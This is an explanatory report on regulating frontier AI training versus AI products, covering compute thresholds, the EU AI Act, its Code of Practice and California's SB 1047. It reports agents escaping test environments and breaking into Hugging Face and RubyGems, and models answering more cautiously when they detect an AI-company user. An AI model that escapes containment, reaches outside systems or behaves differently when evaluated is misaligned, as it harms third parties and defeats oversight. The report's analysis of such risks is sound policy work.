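# External oversight and independent testing of frontier AI training runs, compared with regulation of AI products

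## How a frontier model is built, and where rules can apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract, answer a medical question or search a program for security flaws, because its developer trained it on a huge and varied body of data rather than for one job. Few companies build such models; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Many more build products on top of them, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Governments can write rules for the companies that build the models, the companies that sell and use the products, or both. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats that choice as central to the policy debate about frontier AI.

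Aviation has both kinds of rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces all of them but certifies aircraft and airlines separately. A manufacturer with a new aircraft needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the manufacturing. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency sets the standards the design must meet, audits the plant, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. An airline that buys the aircraft needs its own certificate. According to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, inspectors assess how the airline manages hazards, watch it operate an aircraft in proving tests, and return for periodic reviews. The National Academies describe two separate services inside the agency, one for designs, factories and aircraft, and the other for pilots and airlines.

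Development rules resemble the certificates for an aircraft's design and factory. They apply to the developer while it trains, tests and internally uses a model, regardless of what product results. Product rules resemble the regulation of airlines. They apply when someone sells an AI system or uses it for a particular purpose, and they cover any harm it then causes. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer tells the FAA at the outset what the aircraft is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no specific use to report.

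Development rules aim mostly at four severe risks. The first is cyberattack. A model can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, records that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The second is biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The fourth is automated AI research, in which models do the work that produces more capable models, with less and less human labour. People in the field call the full version recursive self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,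 Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement that humans do not oversee. Product rules deal more often with harms tied to a particular use, such as a hiring tool's unfair rejection of applicants.

### The stages of a model's life

A developer first sets a budget and decides how large a model to train, then buys or rents the chips and buys the electricity. For a leading system, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Purchases this large leave records with chip sellers, data-centre owners and power utilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators can use these records to see which companies are scaling up, and roughly predict from the inputs what sort of advance to expect. A rule at this stage could require a developer to notify a government of any planned training run above a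 certain size, or a data-centre owner to report a very large customer.

Pre-training begins after staff have collected and filtered the data. The model receives text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Developers usually track progress by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls in a regular way as computing power increases. In one fit from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), it is proportional to C^−0.057, where C is the computing power used, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 12 percent.

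The loss curve is stored on the developer's own machines, and Kaplan writes that developers rarely share such data. He published Anthropic's curve in December 2026 in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's a month earlier. During pre-training, a rule could require a developer to report the computing power used and the loss reached, or to protect the weights against theft.

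In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Either people judge the answers or a program checks whether a calculation or piece of code is right. This training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant or an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Pre-training loss does not measure these changes. This matters for rule-making because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in ability had come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing at the time of use.

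Only the developer knows which tasks it rewarded and what odd behaviour its staff noticed during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if models acquire them, will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Harm can also start this early. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule could require tests for dangerous abilities during reinforcement learning, isolation of the test machines from the internet, and prompt reports of incidents.

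Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Runs routinely fail midway, and engineers restart them from an earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints also let testers examine the model before training ends. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in ability, so a test result for one may not hold for the one the company later releases. A rule could require tests at set points in a run, storage of checkpoints for later inspection, or a statement of which checkpoint the testers used.

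Internal deployment, a developer's own use of its model, can begin long before release, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences from public use: the model may run in a different configuration from the public version, it may have privileged access to company systems, and the work may carry higher stakes. Outsiders also have less information about internal use, because it doesn't produce the customer complaints and press coverage that follow when a public product goes wrong.

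Even invited outsiders depend on the developer at this point. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and tell readers where a conclusion rested on evidence they would not see.

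There are many proposals for what a rule could require developers to disclose about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers a narrower, more numerical set: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use.

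Before release, the developer usually builds a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. The developer may then let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights private, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall published weights, and users who have them can remove the model's safeguards more easily. Once a model is released, independent researchers can test it, though most information about its training stays inside the company. A rule could require outside testing before release, a published report of the results, or a government's consent.

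The last stage is the products that other firms build on the model. A recruitment company might buy access to a model, add its own instructions and data, and sell the result to employers. The recruitment company and the employers know who used the tool, on whom, and with what outcome, but they know little about how the model was trained. The model's developer sees little of how the tool is used. Rules at this stage could require an employer to test the tool for discrimination, tell applicants about it, or compensate people it harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the developer "upstream" of such firms. It argues that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and that particular high-risk uses still need their own assessments.

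These stages overlap. Developers keep adjusting a model after release, sometimes with further training, and a company may sell one model while using a second internally and training a third.

### Training compute

Legislators who want to single out frontier models need something they can count, and most have chosen training compute: the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training, a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

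C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (or weights) active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. N counts only active parameters because many models send each token through only part of the network, and the idle parameters do no arithmetic for that token. The factor 6 covers a forward and a backward pass through the model, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about four more. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) credits the formula to the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues.

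Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Compute for reinforcement learning has to be estimated separately because 6ND does not apply directly. The model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which takes only forward passes, and the developer may train on just some of them. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole run then takes 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning accounts for about 22 percent of it. That is slightly above the 10 to 20 percent that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 as the industry's guess for all training after pre-training, a share that many observers expected to rise.

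One can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. If 20,000 chips each peak at 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40 percent of that, together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and finish the pre-training above in about 52 days. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models includes both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. An inspector can use the two methods to check a developer's figures for N and D against its chip logs.

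Neither method specifies what to count. It is unclear whether a week of training repeated after a crash counts twice, or whether the total includes computing power used to produce synthetic training data or run failed experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours counting repeated work and discarded branches, because a developer could otherwise leave large parts of its work out of regulators' sight. It also favours counting the computing power that went into a teacher model, whose outputs the developer uses to train another model. Because the teacher is usually the larger of the two, including it could more than double the total.

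The thresholds are usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the example run lies between them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

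Outsiders can seldom tell whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold. AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the same report. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that relays a later clarification on Twitter.

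### Disclosure, testing, audit and permission

Proposals for "oversight" of a training run can mean four different things. One is disclosure. For example, the developer of the example run might tell a regulator that it used 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and publish its safety framework, the document that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. This informs the regulator, but nobody has checked the information. Brundage and colleagues doubt that disclosure to the public can be enough by itself, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

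Testing measures what the model can do or tends to do. A tester might have it try to break into a practice network, or check whether it gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Either the developer or a third-party evaluator can run such tests. The results are reliable only if the model behaves under test as it would elsewhere, which is no longer a safe assumption. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, which makes the problem harder to spot.

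An audit examines the company. The auditor of the example run would compare the figure of 4.6 × 10^25 with the chip logs, interview staff, and read the records of how managers decided to go ahead. A model can pass every test while its weights sit on a poorly guarded server or managers overrule the safety team, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Krywko reports that there is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents are as useless to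 auditors as none, and that they need access to people above all.

Under a permission rule, the developer may not proceed until someone with authority agrees. In aviation, permission depends on an audit. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency audits the manufacturer's organisation, facility and quality system, tells the manufacturer in writing what to correct, and issues the certificate only when everything complies; the agency can later suspend or revoke it. If permission does not depend on the audit, an auditor can report a serious fault and the developer can still lawfully carry on. Lawmakers who want a permission rule for AI must also choose when it applies, which could be before the training run starts, before the developer's own staff use the model, or before release.

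## The European Union's AI Act: separate duties for models and for products

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, putting development rules and product rules into one law. Chapter V applies to general-purpose AI models, and Chapter III applies to high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive purposes such as hiring. A company that trains a model and also sells a hiring tool based on it must comply with both chapters. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they sell in the EU. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is a business or public body that uses a system.

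The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Chapter V through a unit called the AI Office. National authorities enforce most of Chapter III.

### Duties attached to the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Part of the documentation goes to firms that build products on the model, so a recruitment company, for example, can learn something about the model inside its tool.

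The Act sets heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it presumes to pose systemic risk. This term refers to large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The European Commission estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and says that only a handful of companies develop them.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Pre-training in the example run takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 52 days, so the run would pass 10^25 after about 14 days. Its developer would have to give notice sooner than that, because it knew the planned size when it reserved the chips. According to the Act's recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, training takes so much planning that providers can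 tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold.

This is disclosure, not permission. The developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to start the run, finish it or release the model.

Article 55 adds four continuing duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.

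One objection to the threshold is that it is becoming outdated. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations covers more models each year, including some well behind the frontier, and it can miss a smaller model with unusual abilities. The Commission says on its website that the 10^25 figure is under review. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. These provisions address the objection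 about as well as a law with a numerical threshold can, but officials can only designate an unusual small model if they hear about it.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Joining is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that does not join must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

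The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers only models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to produce two main documents.

The safety framework covers the company as a whole. In it, the developer must set out the risks it tests for, its planned responses, the level of risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that companies can copy, also has a heading for the dates by which the developer expects its models to reach higher tiers of risk. A signatory must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework must also name points during development when staff will run lighter tests, for instance after a certain amount of training compute. The Code therefore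 affects the training run itself, although the company chooses these points.

The model report covers a single model, and the developer must send it to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. It describes the model and its expected behavior, the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Those reasons are probably the most useful part for a regulator, because they form an argument that somebody can check. The public gets summaries of both documents only where publication would help people assess or reduce a systemic risk.

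The Code also turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk unless it is comparably safe to a model already shown to be safe, or the signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

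The first exception mostly helps companies that follow behind the leaders or release small updates. The safety comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer whose new model clearly outperforms everything before it will therefore struggle to claim that an older model is equivalent. The second exception is easier to meet, because the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search, and few organisations have the staff and security to test a frontier model at short notice. Even where neither exception applies, the developer selects the evaluator.

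Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among them. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the website AI for Less Suffering, and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. He was right that the Code is more detailed, since Article 55 never mentions external evaluators. But companies that don't sign still have the same duties under the Act, and they have to persuade the Commission that their own methods comply without knowing in advance what it will accept.

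### Inspection and enforcement

The model duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering changes and fining providers.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

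The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure for such an evaluation, up to the same level of access as the provider's own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at, since the provider could otherwise learn what they are worried about. When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert who fails the criteria.

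The same regulation gives the Commission a power close to a veto. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on first examination, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the model goes out if the Commission doesn't spot a problem.

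Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the Commission was investigating both after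 their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. None of this reporting describes an actual recall, a fine or an evaluation under Article 92.

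A more serious objection than the age of the threshold is that the system relies on the developer to count its own compute, write its own framework, choose the evaluator and report its own incidents. Incident reporting has already failed in one case. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

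The Commission says it already has everything it needs, and Benifei agrees about the legal powers. But he told Soares that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The staffing figures support him. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. They can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, who are the only source here that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation or on officials already knowing where to look.

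Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a different problem with Soares. A provider threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify safeguards in advance, such as no internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. The Act lets the Commission demand that a provider reduce a risk, so his proposal may not require a new law.

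### Models that have not reached the market

It is unclear how the Act applies to the incidents of 2026, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for research and prototypes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before that point.

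The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

Article 52 gives the Commission some support, because its notification deadline can fall in the middle of training, which would be odd in a law that did not apply to a model until release. The two positions fit together reasonably well for a model that the company means to sell, because once the model is headed for the market, its provider has to manage the risks of developing it too. They are harder to reconcile for a model that the company keeps for itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps staff with AI research may meet neither condition, which is one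 reason *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* left the question open.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act. A court could decide either way on whether that covers an agent that breaks out of a test and into somebody's servers. Although the agent reaches real systems, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and a breakout is an accident in a trial that was supposed to stay inside. Until a court rules, the AI Office has a clearer basis for asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the models they already sell in Europe, and about whether they have kept the promises they made when they signed the Code.

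### Duties attached to the product

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, not on its training compute. The Act lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management, and it separately covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. In employment, the list includes tools that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide on promotion or dismissal. A CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or on a tiny model trained on a laptop.

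A recruitment company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model is the provider of the hiring system. It will have to run a risk-management process, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, write instructions for employers, and make the system appropriately accurate and secure. It usually doesn't also become the provider of the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the company retrains the model heavily, and the rough threshold is one third of the original training compute.

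Before selling the hiring tool, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. Outside inspectors assess some products, but the provider of a hiring tool checks its own work. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. An aircraft manufacturer could not certify its own design this way. A frontier developer under the Code of Practice also faces more independent testing before release than the seller of a hiring tool, because it normally has to admit outside evaluators.

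The Act makes up for some of this with duties on people who use the system. The provider has to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The employer, as deployer, has to assign this oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. It must also follow the instructions, monitor how the tool performs, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the part the tool played, a right that Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists alongside the right to complain to a national authority. There is no comparable right for models, and the model duties are owed to a regulator because nobody can identify an individual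 whom a training run treated unfairly.

Hardly any of this applies yet. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The table gives the main current dates, including those for the liability law discussed below.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, such as manipulative systems |
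| 2 August 2025 | Model duties, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties, for models already on the market before August 2025 |
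| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The delay was a concession to complaints about the Act's burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first. In November it proposed the omnibus, and the European Parliament then adopted its own position on the postponement by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards for turning the legal requirements into everyday procedures were not ready, and companies would have had to comply without them.

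That complaint about timing is fair, and it applied more to products than to models. Thousands of firms, many of them small, sell or use high-risk systems. The substantial model duties fall on a handful of companies that can each afford a training run costing tens of millions of euros, and the omnibus did not delay enforcement of those duties. As a result, the EU can already demand the weights of a frontier model but cannot yet enforce the Act's requirements for a tool that rejects job applicants. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law protect those applicants in the meantime.

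Enforcement of the product rules will also be spread across more authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The recruitment company would therefore answer to a national authority. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

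### Compensation after harm

The AI Act does not itself entitle injured people to damages. The revised Product Liability Directive, a separate EU law that member states have to write into their national law, lets people claim damages for some harms caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted as a product.

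Liability under the directive is strict. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Because defects in AI are hard to prove from outside, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act may help a claimant. The maker of a defective component is liable together with the maker of the finished product, so a person harmed by a product built on a defective model can also claim against the company that trained the model.

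The covered damage is death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private property and destruction of personal data. Discrimination alone is not covered, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would have to rely on equality law.

The directive offers little for accidents during development, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market. Gori mentioned to Soares the related argument that a product left the manufacturer's control against its will, and asked whether a developer should only have to say that it didn't want the accident, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive over the July break-in anyway, because only natural persons can claim under it.

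## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the case for regulating uses

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have put duties on the companies that train frontier models and almost none on the firms that build products with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it took no account of how people use AI. Investors and federal officials have since gone further, arguing that governments should not regulate training and should rely on existing law, above all on lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed.

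### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The example run would have fallen below both thresholds. It takes 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its pre-training occupies 20,000 chips for 52 days, or about 25 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, pre-training costs $50 million, and reinforcement learning would have to cost as much again to reach the cost threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could have adjusted the $100 million minimum only for inflation.

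The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of similar gravity. A hiring tool that rejected applicants unfairly would not have qualified.

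Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how staff would test for critical harm and when the company would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request. Data-centre operators had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to cut the customer off.

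The bill would have required a developer, before releasing a covered model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and record its tests so that others could repeat them. The same duties would have applied before the developer used the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company therefore could not have used a covered model for its own research without assessing it first. Whether EU law requires this remains unclear. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited both use and release.

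Under SB 1047, a developer would not have needed the state's permission to proceed, because no official had to agree with its assessment. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations, not individual models. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that proceeded in violation of the bill.

After release, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Whether or not it had released the model, it would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and judged, among other things, whether the managers responsible for compliance had real authority.

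Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a $100 million run, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million, far below the $500 million in damage that the bill treated as critical. But the attorney general could also claim damages, and injured people could still sue under other laws, which the bill left in place.

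### The veto

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

He has proved partly right. SB 1047 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, at least until the state lowered its compute threshold. That is a reason to choose a better threshold, or to cover companies instead of models as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but not to stop regulating development.

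Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is a good objection to a rule about discrimination or privacy, where nearly everything depends on the setting, but a much weaker one to a rule about cyberattacks and weapons, where the attacker chooses the setting. A model that drafts emails for one customer can write attack code for another. The bill also placed its duties on the developer, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it.

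The California Chamber of Commerce was relieved by the veto, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's co-sponsors said the country had lost its most promising opportunity for guardrails on AI development. A year later, Newsom moved some way towards development rules when he signed SB 53, a narrower successor that relies mainly on disclosure.

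### The case for leaving training alone

A hospital, a novelist and a hacker can all use the same model. The harm each might do depends on facts the developer doesn't have during training, such as who relies on the output and whether anyone checks it. Officials can learn those facts, and measure how often the system fails, by examining a particular use. If they examine the training run instead, they have to guess which of thousands of possible uses will go wrong, and any restriction strict enough for the hacker also burdens the novelist. Most of the harmful uses, such as committing fraud with a chatbot, are already illegal.

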